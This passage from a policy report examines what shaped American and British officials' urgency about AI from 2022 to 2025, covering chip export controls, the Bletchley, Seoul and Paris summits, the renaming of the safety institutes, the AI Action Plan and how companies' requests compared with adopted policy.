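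Until that month, developers had no clear federal duty to report such incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that laws in California, New York and Illinois cover incident reporting. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". It defines the term mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have covered the visa forms or the Medicare portal. On 9 October the task force told all AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and that doing so was "not optional". Its statement did not specify a penalty for failing to comply.

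## Where Biden administration officials said their urgency came from

On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration barred American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. Vice President Kamala Harris hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House the following May. Some officials therefore felt urgency about AI before the executive briefings that critics usually have in mind. The fullest account of what convinced them comes from Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI. His account begins with research that a developer had published, so it is hard to say how independent of the companies he was.

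### The chip controls of 2022

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration disclosed part of the policy on 1 September 2022 and the rest five weeks later. The planning had started much earlier. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He said the group included Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, and that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave them "a lot of rope" while the world was occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

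Papers from 2020 support the group's claim to have seen this early. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* traces the policy to work that three of them published that year at CSET, which a funder concerned with AI risk had paid to set up. In February Chhabra and several co-authors proposed that the United States and its allies coordinate their exports of leading AI chips. In April Khan and a co-author argued for controls on the machines that make chips. In August Buchanan warned that the United States was running out of time to restrain China's access to computing power.

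Their reasons for wanting the controls varied. WIRED interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts. Some said they had AGI explicitly in mind, and some were thinking of automated hacking, propaganda or engineered pathogens. Others, whose main worry was not AI, pointed to reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles.

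In 2022, Sullivan ran a planning exercise from the White House Situation Room on an AI race with China. Its scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. The results are classified. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said that even before ChatGPT "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything".

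Buchanan maintains that the controls made sense whether or not AGI was coming, because the same chips help with nuclear weapons and codebreaking. That is a good defence of the policy, but it doesn't establish what motivated the people who wrote it. The controls are strong evidence that one small group felt an early sense of urgency about AI capabilities, but weaker evidence that the administration as a whole expected AGI. The Commerce Department wanted a narrower list of restrictions than the White House did, and its secretary, Gina Raimondo, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

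Nvidia, the company with the most obvious stake in the controls, tried to stop them. Sullivan told The Verge that Nvidia objected in 2022 that it would lose a lot of money. Nvidia makes chips and does not count as a developer here, but its opposition weakens the case that the AI industry talked officials into the controls.

### What convinced Buchanan

Buchanan became interested in AI around 2014 and says that between 2018 and 2020 he became convinced of its importance for international affairs. He calls a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" probably the strongest technical signal. Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic wrote it while they were at OpenAI. They found that language models' error in predicting text fell smoothly as computing power grew. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about 11 percent, provided the model and its training data grew too.

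The regularity mattered to government planners because, if more computing reliably produced a better model, a country that controlled the chips controlled the pace of AI progress. Buchanan saw from OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out that May, that large investments did produce more capable models. But the formula predicts a model's error score, not the score at which it could do an engineer's job. The paper therefore supports Buchanan's view of chips much better than it supports any date for AGI.

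Both pieces of evidence came from a developer, which seems to support the critics. However, the paper was public, and an independent observer would have read it too. Unless the paper was misleading, a belief that follows reasonably from it is not inflation as this report defines it. Outsiders could examine the paper's method, though few could afford to repeat it at full scale. DeepMind, another developer, produced the 2022 study that substantially revised the paper's advice on how to divide computing between larger models and more data.

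The idea of restricting computing power also has mixed origins. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to early work on AI safety, including a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. It argues that a general worry about misuse later became a worry about China. One of the researchers it names, Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI when the 2018 report came out.

Buchanan describes one case of companies influencing the government directly. He told ChinaTalk that the government knew things about biology that developers didn't, and that "the companies were the first ones who told us that". He said their requests for help were a reason for creating the AI Safety Institute. This fits Amodei's account of briefing officials privately on biological risks in 2023. Companies benefit from free expert testing, but a company that was exaggerating the risks would have reason to avoid it, because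 people who know the subject better could check its claims.

Buchanan disclosed in the same interview that he now does some advising for Anthropic and other companies. Chhabra leads Anthropic's national security policy. Buchanan's advising is a reason for some caution when he looks back and ranks a paper by Anthropic's founders first, though neither role affects what the two wrote in 2020.

### A chatbot in the Oval Office

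Biden's own interest seems to have come more from seeing AI work. In the spring of 2023, his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him ChatGPT. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) dates this to March, and *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (Diamond) to early April. An aide asked ChatGPT to summarise a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. ChatGPT also explained the case for a first grader and wrote a legal brief, according to Time's 2024 profile *Arati Prabhakar*.

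The Time profile suggests that Biden might never have signed his executive order on AI that October without this demonstration. A profile of Prabhakar has an obvious reason to emphasise her role, and Biden's aides named more influences. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed thought the film gave Biden more to worry about, though it came out months after the laptop demonstration.

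Biden also listened to scientists, including a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who talked about using AI to explain the origins of the universe. He questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several meetings. He believed the government had acted too late on social media and told his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace."

Most of what Reed listed was already possible in 2023, so Biden could be alarmed by it without trusting anyone's forecast. But a demonstration can mislead, because it shows a chatbot's fluency better than its reliability. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Someone watching a chatbot write a brief in the Oval Office would have had to look up the cases to notice that problem.

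Harris drew on different evidence. In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, she acknowledged threats to human existence but argued that "existential" should also describe harms people were already suffering. Her examples included an elderly patient who loses health coverage because of a faulty algorithm and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Boak and O'Brien report that labour and civil rights groups had been pressing the White House on such harms. Harris had met the developers' chief executives six months earlier, but the speech doesn't read as if they had supplied its argument.

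### What senators took from the hearings and forums

When Sam Altman testified in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recorded imitation of his own voice. Software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal warned that such software could also have made him appear to endorse Ukraine's surrender. Like Biden, he had been impressed by something he heard for himself. He compared the moment with Congress's failure to act on social media.

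By July Blumenthal was also using a developer's argument. Opening the hearing at which Amodei and Bengio testified, he said that a number of the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away. He added that the dangers might come sooner because of the quantity and speed of chips and the effectiveness of algorithms. Amodei had named the same three factors in his written testimony, but he had given a range of two to three years and attached a condition about guardrails. Blumenthal used only the lower figure and left out the condition. Amodei's testimony almost certainly shaped this statement, but Blumenthal added some of the urgency himself.

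Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI and that everyone in the room had raised a hand. He reported learning that regulation had broad support, not that a danger was near. The show of hands also didn't commit the executives to any particular rule.

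### Sullivan's warnings of January 2025

Sullivan's warnings became much starker in the administration's last week. On 13 January a reporter asked him to name the greatest national security threat facing the next administration. He said China or Russia would be the easy answer but chose AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Days later he called Axios to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. He listed the spread of extremely lethal weapons, mass job losses and "an avalanche of misinformation" as dangers, but added that he was not "an AI doomer".

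Sullivan was expressing both capability urgency and risk urgency. Axios reported in the same article that, in private, Biden's senior officials always returned to the goal of beating China and treated other worries as secondary. This is Axios's summary of unnamed officials, but if it is accurate, the administration's private urgency was more about capability than its public statements suggested.

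Sullivan described his sources that summer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He had met the leaders of all the frontier developers, as well as investors, academics and AI-sceptical technologists. Demonstrations early in his time in office "definitely made an impression", though he didn't say who gave them. Because very capable people disagreed, he concluded that transformative AI was a distinct possibility within a couple of years but not certain even by 2030.

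This is roughly what one would expect from an official who discounts advice from people with a stake in the outcome. But he gave the interview six months after leaving office, and by then he had read *AI 2027* and called people to ask how plausible it was, so his measured view that summer may differ from his view in January.

Sullivan did identify one conversation that influenced him. Marc Andreessen, an investor with a large stake in AI, told him that a national security adviser should think about the benefits of the world running on American AI as well as the dangers. Sullivan called this "a very fair point". Andreessen's advice would tend to increase urgency about AI capabilities while drawing attention away from risk.

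### Buchanan's forecast and the charge of repeating industry timelines

In March 2025 Buchanan appeared on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein said that people in AI labs, researchers and former White House officials had been telling him AGI would arrive during President Trump's term. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* attributes that estimate to Buchanan himself. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Buchanan told Klein that the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something it did not expect to arrive while it was in office.

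In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus replied that the industry needs people to believe AGI is imminent in order to justify its valuations, and that it has "fooled a lot of people in government who aren't technical experts". He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. He said language models still invented facts and failed to apply abstract rules to unfamiliar cases, problems he had described in 2001. He also argued that export controls rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near, but the officials had varied motives, which contradicts his argument.

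The charge doesn't fit Buchanan's view of computing power well, because he published that view before he joined the administration and could cite a measured trend. It is more plausible for the prediction of AGI by January 2029. That prediction depends on judging how much ability each drop in error scores will bring, and developers were the most confident people making that judgement.

Buchanan came closest to an answer in the interview itself, after Klein complained that officials expected an enormous change but had no plan for it. Buchanan called for "intellectual humility" and said it was consistent to "draw the lines on the graph" without knowing what policy 2027 would need. So he presented his forecast as his own extrapolation. Marcus welcomed the remark as a concession about timing, then added a note that Klein thought Buchanan had been more uncertain about policy than about dates.

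By late 2025 Buchanan, now a former official, saw AI progress speeding up, and his evidence again came from a developer. He told ChinaTalk that Google's AlphaEvolve had found a way to do matrix multiplication, a basic operation in training AI, 23 percent better. Google itself had made a more modest claim, reporting a 23 percent gain in one component of its training software, which shortened the training of its Gemini model by 1 percent.

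Marcus, too, relied on the industry for some of his evidence that progress was slowing, citing comments by Andreessen and by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He also doubted that AI would match the originality of top scientists within a few years. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have already shown him wrong in at least one field, but they don't settle whether Buchanan's confidence was reasonable in March 2025, when GPT-4.5 had just disappointed many reviewers.

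AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the government under both Biden and Trump a "chief enabler" of the race to AGI, and cites the interview in support. The interview shows that a senior adviser took AGI seriously, but not that a company persuaded him to.

Klein's programme introduced Buchanan as someone unconnected to an AI lab, so his forecast sounded to listeners like independent confirmation of what the labs were saying. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2029 a 20 percent chance and thinks an insider is three times as likely to predict it if it is coming than if it isn't. One such prediction raises the estimate to 43 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 69 percent. If the second speaker is relying on the first, the estimate should stay at 43 percent.

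### Checking the accounts

| Official | Developers | Government tests | Academics and other outsiders | Demonstrations or own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Scaling-laws paper, GPT-3, requests for help on biology | A hacking competition, after his views had formed | His own research before 2021 | Little access in office |
| Sullivan | Heads of all frontier developers | None named | Academics, investors, sceptical technologists | Early demonstrations; little use in office |
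| Biden | Meetings with executives | None named | Scientists, civil society groups | ChatGPT, fake images, voice cloning |
| Harris | Meeting with chief executives | None named | Cases of harm like those civil rights groups raised | None named |
| Schumer | Executives at the forums | None named | Researchers, unions, civil rights groups | None named |
| Blumenthal | Amodei's testimony | None named | Bengio and other witnesses | His own cloned voice |

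Officials rarely cited government tests because few existed. The AI Safety Institute published its first test of a new frontier model in November 2024, two months before the administration left office. The competition Buchanan mentioned was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in 2024 and 2025 to test whether AI could find and fix software flaws. He had pushed for it in 2023 and said it "told us a lot".

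Officials also lacked the easiest check on what companies told them, which was regular use of the models. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the models were not accessible on government computers, even on unclassified networks, for basically his whole time in the White House. Sullivan uses AI constantly now but used it much less while he was working on the issue every day. People who try a model on familiar work soon find failures that a visitor has no reason to show in a prepared demonstration.

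People are also poor at identifying what persuaded them. In an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. An official may likewise credit a technical paper when a chief executive's confidence over dinner was more persuasive, or the reverse.

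Hindsight also biases these accounts. Buchanan said that many hypotheses he held in 2021 but couldn't prove had since come true, and his 2020 article confirms that he held the main one. But interviewers seek out officials whose predictions came true, and rarely those who were equally sure about a technology that never became important. ChinaTalk's host raised this problem when he asked whether picking AI had been "just happenstance".

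Relying on published research avoids some of these problems, but developers choose what to publish. Marcus pointed to press reports that OpenAI's Orion project, which was meant to be GPT-5, was late and disappointing. OpenAI eventually released it as GPT-4.5. An official who followed only the company's announcements would have learned about each successful model on release day, but about Orion's troubles months late or not at all.

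## The change from safety to opportunity in official statements, 2023 to 2025

Speeches and declarations are more reliable evidence than officials' memories of what persuaded them, because their dates and wording are fixed. Between 2023 and 2025, British and American officials kept describing AI as one of the most important technologies in history but warned less about its dangers. The American change was much larger than the British one and came before Sam Altman's best-known change of message to Congress, so the companies' public statements probably didn't start it.

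### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in 2023, stressed AI's promise or its danger depending on the occasion. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that June, he said Britain had to "act quickly" to remain one of the world's technology capitals. In October, in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) at the Royal Society, he said that it would be easy to talk about AI's opportunities, but that the responsible choice was to talk about its dangers.

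Sunak then quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of three developers had signed in May. He said that because so many of the biggest developers were warning of these risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". Few officials have acknowledged developers' influence on them so openly.

Sunak also had evidence from his own government, which published its analysis of AI's risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He discounted some of what he had heard, calling a loss of control over AI one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases", noting that some experts thought it would never happen, and telling the public not to lose sleep over it. He announced an institute to test the companies' models, because developers shouldn't be "marking their own homework", and declined to "rush to regulate". It is hard to see where developers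 inflated Sunak's sense of risk, since he used their warnings mainly as a reason to check the developers themselves.

A week later, at the first AI Safety Summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the British government published. They wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called the need to understand these risks "especially urgent". But they opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

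The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a leaders' declaration for "Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI" (*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, treats the addition of innovation to the title as an early sign of the later change from safety to opportunity. That reading puts a lot of weight on the title, since the Bletchley text had already praised innovation.

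The most concrete result in Seoul was a voluntary safety commitment by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, to write frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier models tolerable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, calls this the summit's most significant outcome and notes that China did not sign the declaration this time. In mid-2024, governments were still adding opportunity to their statements without removing the risks.

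### Vance in Paris, and two refusals to sign

The French hosts of the third summit, in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit. In January, the British and French governments had already called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in their foreword to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, but added that nobody would adopt it without safety.

Vice President JD Vance kept the first half of that message and mostly dropped the second. He told the summit on 11 February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that he put AI "on par with the invention of the steam engine". Sunak had compared it with the industrial revolution, so they hardly differed on how much AI mattered.

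Vance did say that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but he gave no example of one he would keep. The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda* (2025) quotes this qualification, which shorter accounts of the speech tend to omit.

Vance also rejected a warning from the industry. He said that AI would never replace human beings and that too many of the industry's leaders "really miss the point" when they talk about workers losing their jobs. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reproduces the passage. Vance agreed with developers that AI was transformative but dismissed their fears about it, so he was not simply repeating what companies told him.

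The summit closed with a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Sixty countries signed it, including France, India and China, but Britain and the United States declined. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson who said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a fellow peer that July.

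The American government gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions wide speculation that language about diversity and inclusivity had put the administration off.

Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign was that the statement contained too little about a danger, though commentators often cite the British and American refusals together as a retreat from safety. Some people doubted Britain's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A trade body for British AI businesses welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington. In any case, the statement was mostly about access, trust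 and sustainability, so signing it would have shown little about how worried either government was.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and called AI a "once-in-a-generation opportunity". Later in the speech, he said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

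Kyle could support his warnings with the institute's own research. Its scientists had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tested, and in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. The institute depended on developers for access to their models, but Kyle didn't have to rely on them for the results. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It also says the institute will not work on bias or freedom of speech, and announces a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

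Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. His tone was quite different from Kyle's. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

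American observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argued that the focus had shifted from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

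Both readings fit part of the evidence. CAISI kept the old institute's job of testing models for dangerous capabilities, which most officials who were worried about AI wanted. But Kyle's scientists would still study how AI might undermine human control, and the Commerce Department's statement has nothing on that subject. The word "demonstrable" also sets a demanding standard. An official who waits for a demonstration will be well protected against exaggerated warnings but poorly prepared for a danger that appears suddenly.

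### The opening pages of the Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published seven weeks later, says on its first page that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that winning would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". The two-page introduction uses the word "race" six times, once for the space race, and never uses "safety". The Bletchley Declaration, which is about one and a half times as long, uses "safe" or "safety" more than ten times.

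| Date | Speaker or text | On AI's promise | On AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sunak | "incredible opportunities" | "humanity could lose control of AI completely" |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "enormous global opportunities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| February 2025 | Vance | "AI opportunity" | "hand-wringing about safety" |
| February 2025 | Kyle | "once-in-a-generation opportunity" | Loss of control "would be catastrophic" |
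| June 2025 | US Department of Commerce | "transformational advances" | "demonstrable risks" |
| July 2025 | White House, introduction | "a new golden age of human flourishing" | "emerging and unforeseen risks" |

These comparisons exaggerate the change somewhat, because diplomats wrote one text for a safety summit and the White House wrote the other as an industrial strategy. On page 22 of the plan, the White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It expected foreign adversaries to have the same dangerous capabilities soon after American companies did.

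The administration's urgency about risk had therefore narrowed as well as fallen. It still took weapons and hacking seriously, at least on paper, but extinction and loss of control were no longer prominent in its statements. Its urgency about capability was at least as high as Biden's. Biden's officials had also wanted to stay ahead of China, but they hadn't put "dominance" in the first sentence of their main public texts on AI.

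The plan also never mentions AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) approved of the omission, arguing that the term has no clear definition and matters mostly to industry insiders. Leaving AGI out let the White House aim to win a race without taking a position on how soon, or whether, the race would lead to AGI.

### Sacks and Krishnan after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and one of the three officials who had signed the Action Plan, posted that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". In the full text, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, he wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building" and called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". He argued that models still could not set their own goals and that people had to give them context and check their output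 before a business could get value from them.

Sacks' main evidence was that no model had pulled away from its rivals. This is evidence against a single company's AI improving itself so fast that nobody can catch up, but not against several companies reaching dangerous capabilities at about the same time. Sacks conceded that the situation could change, and he thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power, which competition would make harder.

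His colleague Sriram Krishnan was more definite, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but wrong for the next several years, the period that matters to policy. He argued that GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 and in line with the existing trend. One commentator he quotes pointed out that OpenAI had given the GPT-5 name to a cheap, fast model and had not released a stronger one that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

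OpenAI had announced the Olympiad result in July, so an informed observer in August would have weighed it against the disappointing launch. Krishnan seems to have considered mainly the launch. If so, OpenAI's marketing deflated his sense of how fast AI was advancing, because the company raised expectations for GPT-5 and then used the name for a product that couldn't meet them. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted this effect on policymakers, and *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* warned that Washington might get a false impression of stalled progress, as it had earlier read too much into DeepSeek. Hype can make officials too dismissive once a product falls short, although its critics usually expect it to make them too excited.

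Krishnan was still eager to win the race with China, which he described at a conference on 17 September as a contest to have most of the world use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A race for customers doesn't depend on reaching AGI, so an official can pursue it urgently while expecting gradual progress. Defining the race this way also makes safety look like a cost, because delays lose sales to competitors.

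### Whether the companies changed first

In public, officials mostly softened their message before developers did, the reverse of what we would expect if developers had talked them out of worrying. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Vance spoke in Paris three weeks later. Altman did not tell the Senate until May 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

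OpenAI had opposed particular rules earlier. It lobbied Brussels in 2022 and wrote against California's safety bill in August 2024, a month after the Republican platform came out. Those efforts may have made light regulation seem more respectable to officials who already leaned toward it. But in those papers OpenAI objected to the rules, and it did not tell officials that the danger had passed.

Anthropic's case is further evidence that officials did not simply follow the companies. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI as early as late 2026, and in May its chief executive warned of mass unemployment. The Action Plan that followed promised that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it. The administration heard frightening and reassuring messages from different developers and chose between them.

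Company leaders and officials turned away from talk of AGI too close together to show who moved first. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts Altman's confidence in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI with his view in August that the term was not useful. Sacks and Krishnan, both White House advisers, turned against talk of AGI the same month. All three may have been reacting to the same product launch.

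The order of these public statements makes it unlikely that the companies' public change of message caused the officials' change. The companies could still have influenced officials in private. An executive might, for example, have told Trump's advisers in 2024 what Altman told the Senate in 2025, and there would be no transcript of it.

### Elections, DeepSeek, investors and missing harms

The election best explains the American change. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, too soon to be responding to anything his administration had learned in office. According to Platformer, his replacement order three days later effectively ended the requirement for safety testing. Republicans also opposed Biden's order for reasons unrelated to frontier risk. In their platform, they accused it of imposing left-wing ideas on AI, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship was part of the same argument.

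British officials heard from the same developers as American officials, and Britain also changed government, in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives. The new government published a plan for AI opportunities on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, so his administration's policies can't have started the British change, though British ministers already knew he had won. Yet Kyle went on warning about loss of control after Vance had stopped talking about safety. That difference probably came more from domestic politics than from anything the companies said, but a comparison of only two countries can't establish this.

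DeepSeek's R1 model came too late to explain Trump's first order. The Chinese company released it on the day he revoked Biden's order, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later, when the new administration had already chosen its policy. The model may well have influenced the speeches in Paris and Munich, and Kyle cited it as proof of how suddenly AI could advance. Fear of China tends to raise capability urgency directly, but it lowers risk urgency only if officials also believe that caution would make them lose the race, as Trump's advisers did.

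Sacks and Krishnan both came to the White House from venture capital. Investors with stakes in many young companies gain from cheap models, open competition and the absence of licences that favour established firms. Sacks praised cheap models and open competition in his August post. Vance, another former venture capitalist, argued in Paris that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents. Their statements are consistent with their backgrounds, but they might have held the same views without them.

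The White House sided against a developer on chip exports. Amodei argued at the September conference that selling American chips to China would help improve Chinese models. Krishnan answered that the sales would deprive Huawei of revenue and slow its progress. Mowshowitz accused Sacks of repeating the talking points of Nvidia, which sells the chips, "almost verbatim". If he was right, this was industry influence, but from a different part of the industry than the frontier developers.

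The remaining explanation is that the predicted disasters had not happened. It fits Sacks' post in August better than Vance's speech in February. The earliest date in Amodei's warning about biological weapons, for example, was July 2025, so nobody could fairly have called the warning wrong when Vance spoke in Paris. Some harms had also occurred. Kyle said in Munich that criminals had stolen $25 million by imitating bank officials on a live video call, and that reports of AI-generated images of child abuse had risen fourfold in a year.

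Two years without a catastrophe should reassure an official only a little. Suppose that in early 2023 an official saw a 30 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, equally likely to happen in any of those years. If none had happened by early 2025, the chance of one in the remaining eight years would still be about 26 percent. Mowshowitz compared the officials to someone who hears in November 2019 that Covid is probably coming, knows nobody who has it by February, and decides it was a false alarm.

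Sacks held to his position as the year went on. In November he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, three months before Mythos alarmed Vance and others in the administration, he warned that such pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism*, 2026).

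## Company requests compared with the US policies adopted

President Trump's advisers wanted to win an AI race, and in March 2025 the leading companies sent the White House long lists of what they thought that would take. Many of their requests reappeared that July in the AI Action Plan. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* overstated the companies' success when it concluded that, apart from copyright exemptions, the administration seemed ready to give the major developers nearly everything they had asked for. Even if the plan had matched every request, that wouldn't show that the companies had changed anyone's mind.

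### What a match can show

The obvious method is to list each company's requests and mark each one adopted, partly adopted or refused. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, does much of this for the Action Plan and finds many close matches. Dinesh argues that they can't be coincidence, because federal agencies must by law consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule. The Action Plan is a set of recommendations, so the White House could have ignored every comment.

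Suppose a government adopts eight of a company's ten requests, but officials would have adopted seven of those anyway. The company changed one decision at most. Now suppose the government adopts only four of an advocacy group's ten requests, but officials had already favoured just one of the four. The group may have changed three decisions, even though its match rate is half the company's.

Companies can also raise their match rate by asking for what they expect to get. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission by quoting one of Trump's executive orders and Vance's Paris speech. It introduced its ideas for financing data centres as "solutions already proposed by this Administration". Google also quoted Vance. The White House had made its preferences clear in February, when it invited comments and said the plan would "prevent unnecessarily burdensome requirements", according to Platformer's *America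 crafts an AI action plan*.

A match between a company's request and the adopted policy is better evidence of influence when the request is unusually specific, or when officials had earlier leaned against it. Disagreements between companies also provide evidence, because officials can't satisfy both sides and have to reveal which argument they accept. This evidence doesn't meet the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for regulatory capture, but it can rule out some explanations of who persuaded whom.

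### The 2023 commitments and Executive Order 14110

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight more companies joined in September.

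Comparing requests with outcomes reveals little here, because no company would have signed a promise it disliked. Some of the promises described things companies already did. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it that March.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is a better test because it bound companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. No publicly known model had used that much at the time. Developers also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. But they didn't need a licence, and the reporting duty didn't require any particular test.

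Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency that May, and Microsoft had also endorsed licences. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, advised by a central technical body. Biden's order was closer to Google's position, but that is weak evidence of how worried he was, because a president can't create a licensing agency without Congress. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, attacked the whole order as red tape, including the reporting duty.

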